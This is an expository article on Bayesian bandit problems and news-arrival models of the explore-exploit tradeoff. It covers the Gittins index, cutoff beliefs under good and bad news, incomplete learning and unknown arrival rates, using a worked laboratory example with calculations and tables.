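# Bayesian bandits with news arrival as a model of the explore-exploit tradeoff

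## The explore-exploit problem and the Bayesian bandit

The explore-exploit tradeoff is the choice between using the best option one knows and trying another that may be better. It arises wherever people learn about an option mainly by using it, as when a doctor chooses between two treatments, a firm considers a new supplier, or a scientist decides whether to pursue an untested idea. Statisticians and economists usually study it as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit," or slot machine. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and repeatedly chooses which one to play. In the Bayesian version, the gambler starts with probabilities for how well each machine might pay and revises them as results come in.

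A laboratory has two lines of work. One reliably yields results worth 1 a year. The other rests on a doubtful idea, and will yield 3 a year if the idea is right and nothing if it is wrong. The director puts the chance that it is right at 0.3, so the doubtful line is worth 0.9 a year on average. If she compared only this year's expected results, she would stay with the reliable line. She would do the same every year after that, because she would learn nothing about the other line from working on this one. If the idea is right, she would lose 2 a year for good and never find out. Her comparison leaves out the information that a year on the doubtful line would bring along with its results, which she could use in all the years that follow.

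### Beliefs, discounting and the value of information

A project (the older word is arm) is one of the options an agent can work on or use. A safe project has a known payoff. A risky project may be good or bad, and the agent does not know which. The agent exploits a project by collecting its payoff and explores it by gathering information about it, and the same year of work can do both.

The agent's belief is the current probability that the risky project is good, and the prior is the belief at the start. Bayes' rule governs the change from one belief to the next:

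new belief = (old belief × chance of the evidence if the project is good) ÷ (overall chance of the evidence)

Suppose the director starts with a belief of 0.5 that the line is good. A good line has an 18 percent chance of producing a breakthrough within a year, and a bad line never produces one. The probability of a year without a breakthrough is therefore 0.82 for a good line and 1 for a bad one. After such a year, her belief falls to (0.5 × 0.82) ÷ (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41 ÷ 0.91, or about 0.45. If there is a breakthrough instead, her belief rises to 1.

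Discounting gives later payoffs less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes next year and 0.81 if it comes in two years. Discounting is constant when each further year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. With a constant factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1 every year forever, starting today, is worth 10 in total.

A two-year example shows how exploration can be worthwhile. Suppose that the laboratory closes after two years, that the director's belief is 0.3, and that one year on the doubtful line reveals for certain whether the idea is right. Two years on the reliable line are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If she tries the doubtful line first, she expects 0.9 in the first year. In the second, she continues if the idea was right and returns to the reliable line if it was wrong, which gives 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 on average, or 1.44 after discounting,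 for a total of 2.34. Trying the doubtful line lowers her expected first-year payoff by 0.1 but raises her discounted second-year payoff by 0.54, which is the value of the information.

At a belief of 0.1, the same trial would give up 0.7 in expected payoff now for an expected later gain of only 0.18, so she should not run it. The break-even belief is about 0.21. The myopic cutoff, the belief at which the two projects have the same expected payoff now, is one third. Between 0.21 and one third, the director should choose the project with the lower expected payoff now. A longer future widens this range. If the laboratory never closed, the break-even belief would drop to about 0.05.

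### Free information and costly information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian who maximises expected payoff can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024) sets out the short proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. An agent who looks can pick the best act for each possible result, instead of one act to cover them all. She can also ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway, so on average she cannot do worse. She does strictly better unless the same act is best whatever the result. Torsell finds earlier versions of the idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book.

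If the laboratory director's belief is 0.3, a free and perfect test would raise her expected payoff for one year from 1 to 1.6. A free test that could not raise her belief above one third would add nothing to that year's expected payoff, because she would choose the reliable line whatever the result.

Good's theorem assumes that the decision maker gives up a negligible amount to get information. This is seldom true in a bandit problem. The director learns about the doubtful line by working on it, and meanwhile she gives up the reliable line's payoff. The theorem shows that the expected value of information is never negative, but she needs to know how large it is to compare it with the payoff she gives up. To work that out, she also has to know what she would do after every possible result, and after every result that could follow it, which is what makes bandit problems difficult.

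### From Thompson to Gittins

*Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) traces the problem to William Thompson, who asked in 1933 how to divide patients between two treatments with unknown success rates. Thompson wanted to apply Bayes' rule to the results so far, so that fewer patients received the inferior treatment.

The mathematician Herbert Robbins gave the problem its modern form in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). He imagined two coins of unknown bias and a player who earns a dollar for each head. The player's only goal is to collect as much money as possible, not to identify the better coin. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it may lose as much as 50 cents a toss, on average, compared with someone who knows the better coin. Keeping a coin after heads and switching after tails cuts the worst case to about 17 cents.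 Robbins then showed that a player can reduce the long-run average loss per toss to zero by using the coin with the better record, while still tossing each coin at fixed, increasingly rare times regardless of its record. But any finite early loss disappears from a long-run average, so this measure doesn't determine how much exploration is worthwhile when time matters.

With discounting and a prior, that question has a definite answer, but for two decades nobody could compute it except in special cases. In 1956, Bradt, Johnson and Karlin solved the case of one known and one unknown option with a fixed number of trials. They found a critical number such that the agent should try the unknown option as long as this number is at least as high as the known option's success rate. Richard Bellman found a similar rule for an unlimited future with discounting. The problem with several unknown options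 looked hopeless. The statistician Peter Whittle liked to tell how he asked an eminent colleague what he would say to news of a solution, and the colleague replied that the problem was "not of such a nature that it can be solved". The difficulty was that the best choice seemed to depend on the beliefs about all the options jointly, and ten options with a hundred possible levels of belief each have 100^10 combinations.

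John Gittins and David Jones had solved it. They presented the result in Budapest in 1972 and published it in 1974.

### The Gittins index

Gittins and Jones showed that one can compute a number for each project, now called its Gittins index, from that project alone, and that an agent who always uses the project with the highest index maximises expected discounted payoff. With ten projects and a hundred levels of belief about each, the agent needs a thousand index values in total, instead of a table covering every combination of beliefs.

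Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, gives two equivalent definitions. The first is a ratio:

index = the highest attainable value of (expected discounted payoff until stopping) ÷ (expected discounted time until stopping)

Here the agent may choose any stopping rule that uses the project at least once and relies only on what has happened so far. Under the other definition, which is easier to picture, the index is the payoff a safe project must offer to make the agent indifferent between starting with it and starting with the risky one.

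Suppose the laboratory runs forever, the belief in the doubtful line is still 0.3, and one year of work on it still reveals the truth. A safe payoff of s a year is worth 10s. The doubtful line pays an expected 0.9 in the first year. After that, there is a 0.3 probability of payoffs worth 30 and a 0.7 probability that the director returns to the safe line, worth 10s. With these later payoffs discounted by a year, the total is 9 + 6.3s. The two plans are equal when s is about 2.43, so the director should start with the doubtful line, which pays 0.9 on average, even if the safe line pays 2.4. The threshold is this high because one year reveals the truth, and slower learning would lower it.

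The index thus includes a bonus for uncertainty. In *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*, Yu (2011) proved for a broad class of problems that if two projects have the same expected payoff now, the one the agent knows less about is more desirable. The bonus can outweigh a lower expected payoff. Weber compares two drugs, one with more than twice as many trials as the other. The drug with more trials has the higher estimated success rate, but the other has a slightly higher index, 0.5163 against 0.5156, and should go to the next patient.

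Looking only one step ahead can lead to the wrong choice. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives a small example. An agent holds a prize of 10 and may open either or both of two boxes, for a fee of 1 each, before keeping the best prize found. Box A contains 14 with probability one half and box B contains 18 with probability one fifth; otherwise they are empty. If the agent could open only one box, A would be the better choice, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But the agent can open the second box if the first is empty, so starting with A yields 11.3 on average after fees, while starting with B yields 11.4. The Gittins indices, 12 for A and 13 for B, correctly rank B first.

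### Why ranking projects one by one works

Weber's lecture includes a proof that needs very little algebra. In it, a gambler pays a charge for every period in which he uses a project, and may stop whenever he likes. The project's index is the highest charge at which he would agree to start. If the project does badly, its index falls below the charge and he wants to quit, so the house lowers the charge to the new index, just enough to keep him playing. If the project does well, the charge stays the same. The charge on each project can therefore fall but never rise.

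On these terms, the expected payoffs from any strategy are at most equal to the charges the gambler pays under it. Because discounting shrinks later amounts, he pays the largest discounted total if he pays the highest charges first. With charges of 10, 10, 9 and 5 on one project and 20, 15, 7 and 4 on another, the total is largest in the order 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 4. He pays in this order if he always uses the project with the highest index. He also breaks even on average, because he never leaves a project while it is doing better than its charge. His expected payoffs therefore equal the largest total of charges that any strategy could produce, so no other strategy can beat them.

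The argument works only if the sequence of charges on one project stays the same whatever the gambler does with the others. Most of the theorem's conditions serve to secure this:

- Projects are independent. Results on one carry no information about another.
- Unused projects stay frozen. Neither their quality nor the agent's belief about them changes until the agent comes back.
- The agent uses one project at a time.
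- Discounting is constant and the future has no fixed end. Yu notes that this kind of discounting is what splits the problem into separate one-project problems, and that best strategies under other kinds are harder to find.
- Switching is free. For a firm that pays a start-up cost whenever it takes up a project, *Computing an Index Policy for Bandits with Switching* reports substantial gains from a different index.

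The agent must also have a prior and know how each project generates its payoffs. Scully and Terenin call the optimality theorem "rather fragile", but add that index rules often do well in problems where they are no longer exactly optimal.

### What news-arrival models add

Nothing so far restricts the form in which evidence comes. A project might pay a slightly different amount every day, and the agent would learn a little each time. Economists often work with a starker picture, in which nothing happens for a long while and then one event settles the matter. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, survey these models. The simplest of them add three assumptions to the Gittins conditions:

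- A risky project has only two possible qualities, good and bad.
- News is conclusive. A single event removes all doubt about the quality.
- News arrives at a constant rate, which the agent knows. If the project is good, say, the chance of a breakthrough in the next month is the same after ten silent years as on the first day.

The hazard rate is the chance of news in the next instant, given that none has come so far. The third assumption keeps this rate constant for a project of known quality. The agent's estimate of it still changes, because the agent's belief about the project's quality changes.

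In a good-news model, the agent grows more pessimistic while no news arrives, like the laboratory waiting for a breakthrough. In a bad-news model, the agent grows more optimistic, like a company that becomes more confident in a new type of machine with each month that passes without a breakdown. Hörner and Skrzypacz point out that both models are easy to solve because the agent can calculate in advance how its belief will change until news comes, and has nothing left to learn afterward.

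The standard model is the smallest case, with one agent, one safe project and one risky project that the agent can learn about only by using it. In the laboratory example, the reliable line is still worth 1 a year. A good risky line produces breakthroughs worth 15 each at an average rate of 0.2 a year, so it is worth 3 a year, while a bad one produces nothing. The discount rate is 0.1 a year, and the prior probability that the risky line is good is 0.5. At that prior the risky line is worth 1.5 a year on average, so the director should start on it even if she ignores the value of learning. She then has to decide how long to continue without a breakthrough before switching to the reliable line.

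Robbins described the two-coin problem as a simplified form of "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience". How we learn and how we should learn are questions that call for different evidence. Whether the model's best policy is good advice depends on how closely a real choice fits the assumptions, and on how much an agent loses by following the policy where they fail. To find out whether the model describes people, we have to observe what they do when they face such choices. Someone who departs from the policy may be making a mistake, or may have noticed that her projects resemble one another or change while she is not working on them. Even if people did follow the policy closely, that would not make it good advice where news arrives some other way.

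## How the standard news-arrival model works

In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) studied what happens when several people can watch one another experiment and each would rather let the others do it. The standard model began as their point of comparison, the easier case of one person working alone. Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003) derive the best policy for that case in two pages of the working paper with the same title. Economists have built on the model ever since, and Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) call it the "workhorse model" in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*.

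### The set-up

The safe project has a yearly payoff of s, and a good risky project has a larger yearly payoff of g. A bad risky project yields nothing. In the good-news version, a good project produces news at a rate of L per year while the agent works on it, and a bad one never does.

At a discount rate of r, a payoff t years away is worth exp(−rt) of its face value today, so a steady payoff of s per year forever is worth s/r today. Yearly figures are easier to compare than lifetime totals, so all values below are yearly equivalents. A plan's yearly equivalent is the steady yearly payoff that, if received forever, would be worth as much today as the plan.

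In the original model, the payoff is itself the news. A good project pays in occasional lumps, and the first lump is the breakthrough. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) instead assumes that payoffs build up unseen and that the agent learns about quality only from news. Its motivating examples are public policies whose consequences take years to appear and retirement savings, whose early returns reveal little about how they will turn out. With good news, both versions lead the agent to the same policy, because the expected payoff and the chance of news are the same at every belief. The difference matters with bad news, because an agent who could see a good project's payoffs could learn from them without waiting for a breakdown.

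From here on, the laboratory example uses the unseen-payoff version, so the director cannot tell what work on the doubtful line is worth until news comes. The parameters are still s = 1, g = 3, r = 0.1, L = 0.2 and a prior of 0.5.

### What silence does to the belief

A good project stays silent for t years with probability exp(−Lt), and a bad one stays silent for certain. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds, the probability that the project is good divided by the probability that it is bad:

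odds after t silent years = starting odds × exp(−Lt)

With an arrival rate L of 0.2, each year without news multiplies the odds that the project is good by 0.82, so the odds halve about every 3.5 years. If the director starts at even odds, they fall to 1 to 2 (a belief of one third) after 3.5 years and to 1 to 4 (a belief of one fifth) after 6.9 years. The belief p falls at the rate Lp(1 − p), so it drops fastest when she is most uncertain and then levels off. It never reaches zero, because a good project can go any length of time without producing news.

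### When to give up

The myopic cutoff is s/g, or one third, and the director's belief reaches it after 3.5 years. After that, the doubtful line has the lower expected payoff, and the only reason to continue it is that news might still come.

Suppose her belief is p, and she is deciding whether to leave now or to carry on for one more short stretch of time, dt, and then leave if nothing has happened. Carrying on costs her the difference in expected payoff, (s − gp)dt. With probability pL dt it brings news. In that case she stays on the project and gains g − s a year forever, which is worth (g − s)/r. Cost and benefit are equal when

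s − gp = pL(g − s)/r

and solving for p gives the cutoff belief:

p* = rs / ((r + L)g − Ls)

In the example, this belief is 0.1 ÷ (0.9 − 0.2), or 1/7. At that belief the doubtful line is worth 3/7 a year on average, so staying with it gives up 4/7 a year. News arrives at an expected rate of 1/7 × 0.2 a year and is worth 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20, so its expected value is also 4/7 a year.

Looking only one step ahead led to the wrong choice with the two boxes, but it is enough here because silence can only lower the director's belief. If one more moment of the trial is not worth its cost, the moments after it are worth even less. A longer trial is made up of such moments, so it is not worth its cost either.

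Starting from even odds, the director reaches the cutoff odds of 1 to 6 after 9.0 years without news. For the last 5.5 of those years, she works on the doubtful line even though she expects it to yield less than the reliable one. She then switches to the reliable line. She learns nothing about the doubtful line while working on the reliable one, so her belief stays at 1/7 and she never has a reason to return.

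These results change little if time is discrete. Renault and colleagues use separate periods and find the cutoff in the same way, as the point where the agent is indifferent between taking the safe project forever and trying the risky one a last time. If the director could change lines only once a year, the cutoff under their formula would be 0.155 instead of 0.143, and she would still give up after nine years without news.

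### What the policy is worth

If the idea is right, the director collects 3 a year forever, unless nine years pass without news, which has probability 1/6. In that case she leaves and gets 1 a year instead. Discounting reduces anything that starts nine years from now to 0.41 of its value, so the risk of leaving lowers her expected payoff by 2 × 1/6 × 0.41 = 0.14, to 2.86. If the idea is wrong, she gets nothing for nine years and then 1 a year, which is worth 0.41. The average of 2.86 and 0.41 is 1.64.

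A director who knew the truth from the start would get 3 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 2. About four fifths of the gap between 1.64 and 2 comes from years spent on a wrong idea. The other fifth comes from abandoning a right one, which matters less because it is uncommon and nine years away.

Cripps and colleagues give the general formula for any belief above the cutoff:

value = gp + (s − gp*) × (1 − p)/(1 − p*) × (odds at p* ÷ odds at p)^(r/L)

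The first term, gp, is the agent's expected payoff if she committed to the risky project forever. The rest is the value of being able to leave the project. At the prior, the first term is 1.5 and the rest is 0.14.

A director who left at the myopic cutoff, after 3.5 years, would expect exactly 1.5, the same as one who never left. At that point the belief is one third, and the reliable line forever is worth the same as the doubtful line forever, so switching gains nothing. The option to leave adds value only if the director waits until the reliable line is worth more than staying with the doubtful one forever.

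### When the news is bad

In some projects, news arrives in the form of failures. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) gives the example of lithium-ion aircraft batteries, which are lighter than the older nickel-cadmium kind, but how often they fail becomes clear only with use. After they were suspected of causing fires in several incidents on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350.

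In the simplest bad-news model, a bad project produces news at rate L and a good one never does. Silence for a time t therefore multiplies the odds that the project is good by exp(Lt). If the director starts at even odds and hears nothing for nine years, her belief that the project is good rises to 6/7. Her only decision is whether to start, because once she has started, her belief keeps rising until bad news comes and she has no reason to leave before then.

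If the project is good, starting gives her g forever. If it is bad, she gets nothing until the news comes and s a year after that. The wait is random, with an average length of 1/L, and it reduces the value of the safe payoff to a fraction L/(r + L), which is two thirds in the example. Starting is therefore worth

gp + (1 − p)s × L/(r + L)

Setting this equal to s and solving for p gives the same cutoff as before, rs / ((r + L)g − Ls), or 1/7. Keller and Rady write their model in costs, with p as the probability that the project is bad, but the result is the same. If costs are measured as shortfalls from the best outcome, a good line costs nothing, the reliable line costs 2 a year, and a bad line has breakdowns costing 15 each at a rate of 0.2 a year. Under their formula, the director should stay away from the line if its probability of being bad is above 6/7.

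The same cutoff leads to very different behavior in the two cases. Everyone who hears nothing eventually quits in the good-news case, while in the bad-news case anyone who has started quits only if bad news arrives, and never abandons a good project. At the prior, the doubtful line is worth 1.83 a year to the director with bad news and 1.64 with good news, because a wrong idea takes up an average of five years with bad news and nine with good news.

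The difference is clearest just above the cutoff. At a belief of 0.2, the option of working on the doubtful line raises her value from 1 to 1.13 with bad news, but only to 1.04 with good news. In the good-news model she will soon quit unless news arrives, whereas in the bad-news model her belief rises away from the cutoff as long as no news arrives. On a graph of value against belief, the good-news curve rises smoothly from the safe level, while the bad-news curve has a kink there. Economists often find a cutoff by requiring the curve to be smooth at that point, which is called smooth pasting. Keller and Rady show that this fails with bad news, and that the correct condition is only that the value doesn't jump at the cutoff.

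### Balanced news and the Gittins index

News can also arrive at the same rate whether the project is good or bad. Lizzeri and colleagues call this balanced news and give the example of a clinical trial. The time it takes to get results depends on the number of patients and the pace of treatment, and need not depend on how good the drug is. The director then learns nothing from the absence of news, so her belief stays at 0.5 until news arrives.

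If she starts on a project with balanced news, she stays until bad news comes, if it ever does. Good news doesn't change what she does, because she would have stayed anyway. The project is therefore worth the same as with bad news alone, 1.83 at the prior, and the cutoff is again 1/7.

Lizzeri and colleagues prove more generally that if good and bad news arrive at different rates, the cutoff depends only on the faster rate. For example, when good news is faster, an agent close to the cutoff might try the project briefly, planning to return to the safe project unless she hears good news. Bad news would only make her return a moment earlier, so its rate doesn't affect the cutoff.

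The slower rate still affects how long the director takes to reach the cutoff. Suppose a right idea produces a breakthrough at the rate 0.2 a year, as before, but a wrong one now produces a refutation at the rate 0.1. The cutoff remains 1/7, but silence is weaker evidence against the idea, because a wrong idea might have been refuted by now. The odds fall half as fast, and she waits 17.9 years without news before giving up. A right idea has longer to produce a breakthrough, so she abandons one with probability 1/36 instead of 1/6.

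The cutoff formula also gives the project's Gittins index, the safe payoff that would make the agent indifferent. Write R for what the project pays if it is good, and solve for the safe payoff instead of the belief:

index = pR(r + L) / (r + pL)

Lizzeri and colleagues state this formula for balanced news. Since the cutoffs are the same, it also holds for good news alone and for bad news alone. At a belief of 1/7, the numerator is 3/7 × 0.3 and the denominator is 0.1 + 0.2/7. Both equal 0.9/7, so the index equals the reliable line's payoff of 1, as it should at the cutoff. At the prior, the index is 2.25, above the uncertain line's average payoff of 1.5.

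### Settling for the worse project

If twelve laboratories were in the director's position, each with its own doubtful idea, and six of the ideas were right, five of those six could be expected to produce a breakthrough within nine years. The other seven laboratories would give up, including one whose idea was right. That laboratory would never learn this and would work on the reliable line forever, earning 1 a year when it could have earned 3.

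*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) brought this possibility to economists' attention. It considers a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the best policy will eventually learn the truth about demand, and showed that in general the seller will not if the set of possible prices is finite. In 1984, Andrew McLennan showed that the seller can also fail to learn it when free to charge any price in a range, and called the result "incomplete learning".

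An example from Harrison and colleagues shows how a seller can stop learning while still making sales. The chance that a customer buys at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x, and the seller doesn't know which. At a price of 1, both formulas give a chance of one half, so sales at that price carry no information about which is right. If the seller gives the second formula a probability of two thirds, a price of 1 also maximizes expected revenue from the next customer. A seller who thinks only of the next customer will therefore charge 1 forever and never learn that the best price is 0.78 under the first formula or 1.33 under the second. Rothschild's and McLennan's sellers can also get stuck, even though they take full account of the value of learning.

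Cripps and colleagues call it a mistake when an agent abandons a good project. It is one in hindsight, but a better policy would not have prevented it, because a policy that never abandoned a good project would never abandon a bad one either. When the seven laboratories are about to give up, nobody can tell which of them has the right idea, so all seven would have to carry on to save it. Together they would expect 3 a year from their doubtful lines instead of 7 from their reliable ones, a loss of 4 a year. In return, they would have a 0.2 chance a year of a breakthrough worth 20, an expected gain of 4 a year. They would therefore only break even, and from then on the odds get worse.

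The chance that the agent abandons a good project is the odds at the cutoff, rs ÷ ((r + L)(g − s)), divided by the odds she started with. The table changes one number at a time from the running example, and all cases use good news.

| | Cutoff belief | Silent years before leaving | Chance of abandoning a good project | Value | Value with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.14 | 9.0 | 17% | 1.64 | 2 |
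| Discount rate 0.01 | 0.02 | 18.7 | 2% | 1.90 | 2 |
| Discount rate 0.5 | 0.26 | 5.1 | 36% | 1.51 | 2 |
| Arrival rate 1 | 0.04 | 3.1 | 5% | 1.83 | 2 |
| Arrival rate 0.05 | 0.25 | 22.0 | 33% | 1.52 | 2 |
| Good payoff 5 | 0.08 | 12.4 | 8% | 2.60 | 3 |

Cripps and colleagues note that patience and a larger prize both make abandonment rarer. When news arrives slowly, the director needs a higher belief to continue, yet she stays for 22 years because she learns no more from that much silence than from five and a half years of it in the running example.

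Harrison and colleagues stress that discounting is crucial to McLennan's result. Robbins's player cared only about the long-run average, so he could keep tossing the worse-looking coin now and then forever without lowering it, and would never settle permanently on the wrong coin. A discounting agent loses some payoff from such tosses, but the loss matters less as she becomes more patient. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) proves, for a class of bandits with finitely many possible outcomes, that the expected payoff of any optimal policy approaches the full-knowledge payoff as the discount factor approaches one, whatever the truth is. This holds even though an optimal agent may still settle on the worse project.

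An agent with two risky projects can settle permanently on the worse one, even after good news. Suppose the laboratory has two doubtful lines and no reliable one. Line A is worth 3 a year if it is right and line B is worth 2, and each has a prior of 0.5 and an arrival rate of 0.2. Their indices are 2.25 and 1.5, so the director starts with A. After 5.5 years without a breakthrough, her belief in A has fallen to one quarter and its index to 1.5. From then on she divides her time between the two, keeping their indices level, until one of them produces a breakthrough. If B does, its index jumps to 2 while A's is at most 1.5, so she stays with B for good, although A may well have been right. Lizzeri and colleagues point out that this can happen only because she has to use a project to learn about it.

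### Why the model is easy to solve

Because the belief follows a known path until news comes, as Hörner and Skrzypacz point out, the agent can settle her entire plan at the start. With good news, it comes down to one number, the date T at which she will leave if she has heard nothing. In the running example, a plan with date T is worth

1.5 − exp(−0.3T) + 0.5 × exp(−0.1T)

and ordinary calculus puts the maximum at 9.0 years, the same answer as the cutoff gave. The formula also shows how much the exact date matters, which is not a great deal. Leaving at any time between 7 and 12 years costs less than 1 percent of the value of the best plan. Leaving after 5 years costs about 3 percent, and after 15 about 2 percent.

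Cripps and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris, in which the risky project's payoff fluctuates continuously around an unknown average. The agent learns a little at every moment and becomes more or less optimistic about the project. Two agents with the same prior could hold quite different beliefs after five years, so no stopping date fixed in advance could be the best plan.

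The simple formulas also require conclusive news. In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, Keller and Rady (2010) study projects that pay out at either a high or a low rate, so one payout no longer reveals which kind the agent has. In their 2015 paper on breakdowns, good machines also fail occasionally, so a breakdown lowers the agent's belief that her machine is good without ruling it out, and she may reasonably carry on. Whether she should depends on what she would do after each later breakdown. The best policy still has a cutoff, but Keller and Rady can no longer write down a formula for it.

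The agent switches abruptly from full-time work to none because, in continuous time, half the effort brings half the chance of news at half the cost, so if some effort is worthwhile, full effort is too. Hu and Zou (2025), in *Efficient Resource Allocation in Discrete-time Breakthrough Bandit Models*, instead let the agent divide each period between the two projects and commit to that division until the period ends. The first hours in a period add more to the chance of a breakthrough than the last ones do, since the breakthrough may already have come. They find that the best plan is to give the risky project part of each period, and a smaller part the longer she goes without a breakthrough, but never to give it up completely, though she may still never discover that the project is good.

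## When the arrival rate is not known

The director in the running example does not know whether her idea is right, but she knows that a right idea produces breakthroughs at a rate of 0.2 a year. Few researchers know this rate. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* gives one case where the main unknown was how long success would take and another where it was whether success was possible. In the 1970s the drug company Eli Lilly organized a race to make human insulin from recombinant DNA. Scientists thought all four stages of the work were feasible but did not know how long they would take. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced energy by fusion at room temperature. The laboratories that tried to repeat their experiment did not know whether there was anything to find, and most of them failed.

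In the standard model, the agent knows the arrival rate, so every year without news counts against the project's quality. If the agent is unsure of both the quality and the rate, no news could also mean that the project is good but slow to produce any.

### Acting on the wrong rate

Suppose the director is sure that a right idea produces breakthroughs at a rate of 0.4 a year, but the true rate is 0.2. Her cutoff is 1/11 instead of 1/7, which by itself would keep her on the doubtful line longer. But she also treats the absence of breakthroughs as stronger evidence than it is, so her belief reaches the cutoff after only 5.8 years. By then 32 percent of right ideas have produced nothing, and she abandons all of these.

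The table shows what such mistakes cost. In each row she follows the policy that would be best if her rate were correct.

| Rate she believes | True rate | Silent years before leaving | Chance of abandoning a good project | Value | Value with the correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 32% | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 13.9 | 6% | 1.61 | 1.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 22.0 | 1% | 1.55 | 1.64 |
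| 0.2 | 0.05 | 9.0 | 64% | 1.44 | 1.52 |

Misjudging the arrival rate by a factor of two in either direction lowers the director's expected value by about 2 percent, since the exact leaving date matters little. Misjudging it by a factor of four lowers it by about 5 percent. The director in the last row does worse than if she had no option to leave the doubtful line, because never leaving it has an expected value of 1.5.

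Nothing that happens before she leaves will correct her mistake about the rate. She is certain of the rate, so she treats the lack of a breakthrough only as evidence that the idea is bad. A breakthrough would give her some evidence about the rate, but by then she would no longer need to know it.

With bad news, the same mistake is often harmless. Once the director has started, she continues until a breakdown, whatever arrival rate she assumes. At a prior of 0.5, she would start whatever the rate, because the doubtful line already has the higher expected payoff. A wrong rate changes her decision only if her prior lies between the cutoff she calculates and the correct one.

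### A good project that may be fast or slow

Now suppose she knows that she does not know the rate. A right idea produces breakthroughs at either 0.05 or 0.35 a year, with equal probability, so the average is still 0.2. She starts with three possibilities: the idea is wrong (probability 0.5), right and slow (0.25), or right and fast (0.25). After t silent years their relative weights are

- wrong: W = 0.5
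- right and slow: S = 0.25 × exp(−0.05t)
- right and fast: F = 0.25 × exp(−0.35t)

and she divides each by their sum to get its probability. Her belief p that the idea is right is (S + F) ÷ (W + S + F). News arrives at an expected rate m, which is (0.05S + 0.35F) ÷ (W + S + F).

She makes the same comparison as before. Carrying on for a moment costs her 1 − 3p a year in expected payoff and brings news worth 20 at the rate m, so she should leave when

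1 − 3p = 20m

Putting in the weights and simplifying gives W = 3S + 9F, or

2 = 3 × exp(−0.05t) + 9 × exp(−0.35t)

which holds at 10.5 years. Looking one moment ahead is still enough, because both p and m fall as long as no news comes.

She therefore waits a year and a half longer than she would if she knew the rate was 0.2, yet she abandons 31 percent of right ideas instead of 17 percent. Nearly all the right ideas she abandons are slow. She gives up on 59 percent of the slow ones and 3 percent of the fast ones.

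The director who is unsure of the rate waits longer because years without news lower her belief less. After nine such years, the director who knows the rate gives up, with a belief of 0.14 and an expected rate of news of 0.029 a year. The unsure director still has a belief of 0.25, because a right idea had a 34 percent chance of producing no news for this long, twice the chance at a known rate of 0.2. She expects news at a rate of only 0.018 a year, because her idea, if right, is almost certainly slow to produce it. But with her higher belief, another year on the doubtful line lowers her expected payoff by 0.24, compared with 0.57 for the other director, and the chance of news is worth 0.35 to her.

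The director's best policy now depends on two numbers, her belief that the idea is right and the expected rate if it is. A newcomer who starts with a belief of 0.2 and thinks the two rates equally likely should try the line, because it costs her 0.4 a year and brings news worth 0.8. The director who started at 0.5 leaves when her belief falls to 0.24, so at 0.2 she should no longer be trying it. She would have the same belief and payoffs as the newcomer, but she has watched long enough to rule out most of the chance of a fast breakthrough.

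In this example the refinement adds very little. The best plan has a value of 1.567, and a director who used the average rate and left after nine years would expect 1.565. Learning the rate before starting would help her much more. She would then plan to leave after 6.3 years for a fast idea and 22 for a slow one, and her expected value would be 1.61. Even a rough estimate of how long ideas of this kind take to produce results would help her more than a better calculation.

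### Research races and the gamma prior

Economists studied unknown rates in models of research races, in which firms compete for a single prize such as a patent. The early models assumed that everyone knew the hazard rate. Hussain explains that this amounts to assuming the innovation is feasible, so a firm never has a reason to lose hope.

*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) drops the assumption that firms know the arrival rate, and finds that a rival's progress then has two opposite effects. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm becomes less likely to win, but it also learns that the stage is easier than it feared. A firm that falls slightly behind may therefore speed up, whereas in some earlier models it dropped out.

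*Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) lets firms choose how much to invest. As time passes without success, the firms become more pessimistic, invest less and may leave the race. For given beliefs, each firm tends to invest more when it has more competitors. But the number of firms also affects how fast beliefs change, so more firms need not mean more investment over the whole race.

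According to Hussain, both models with an "unknown hazard rate" allow the rate to be either zero or one positive number, so learning the rate is the same as learning whether the innovation is possible, although Malueg and Tsutsui also have a version with a range of rates. Hussain traces Malueg and Tsutsui's finding that firms quit at a definite date to a fixed cost that each firm pays for as long as it stays in. Without this cost, a firm can cut its effort as it grows less confident that the innovation is possible, and need never stop. Research on cold fusion looks more like this, since it shrank to a low level and then continued.

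A gamma distribution lets the rate take any positive value. Moscarini and Squintani (2007), in *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information*, use it for a race in which each firm pays a steady cost until it wins or quits. The distribution has a shape a and a scale b, and its density at a rate x is proportional to x^(a−1) × exp(−bx). At that rate, the chance of t silent years is exp(−xt). Multiplying the two changes exp(−bx) to exp(−(b + t)x), so the new distribution is again a gamma, with b + t in place of b. The average of a gamma distribution is its shape divided by its scale, and therefore

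expected rate after t silent years = a/(b + t)

The prior works like a record of a successes in b years, to which each silent year adds another year without a success.

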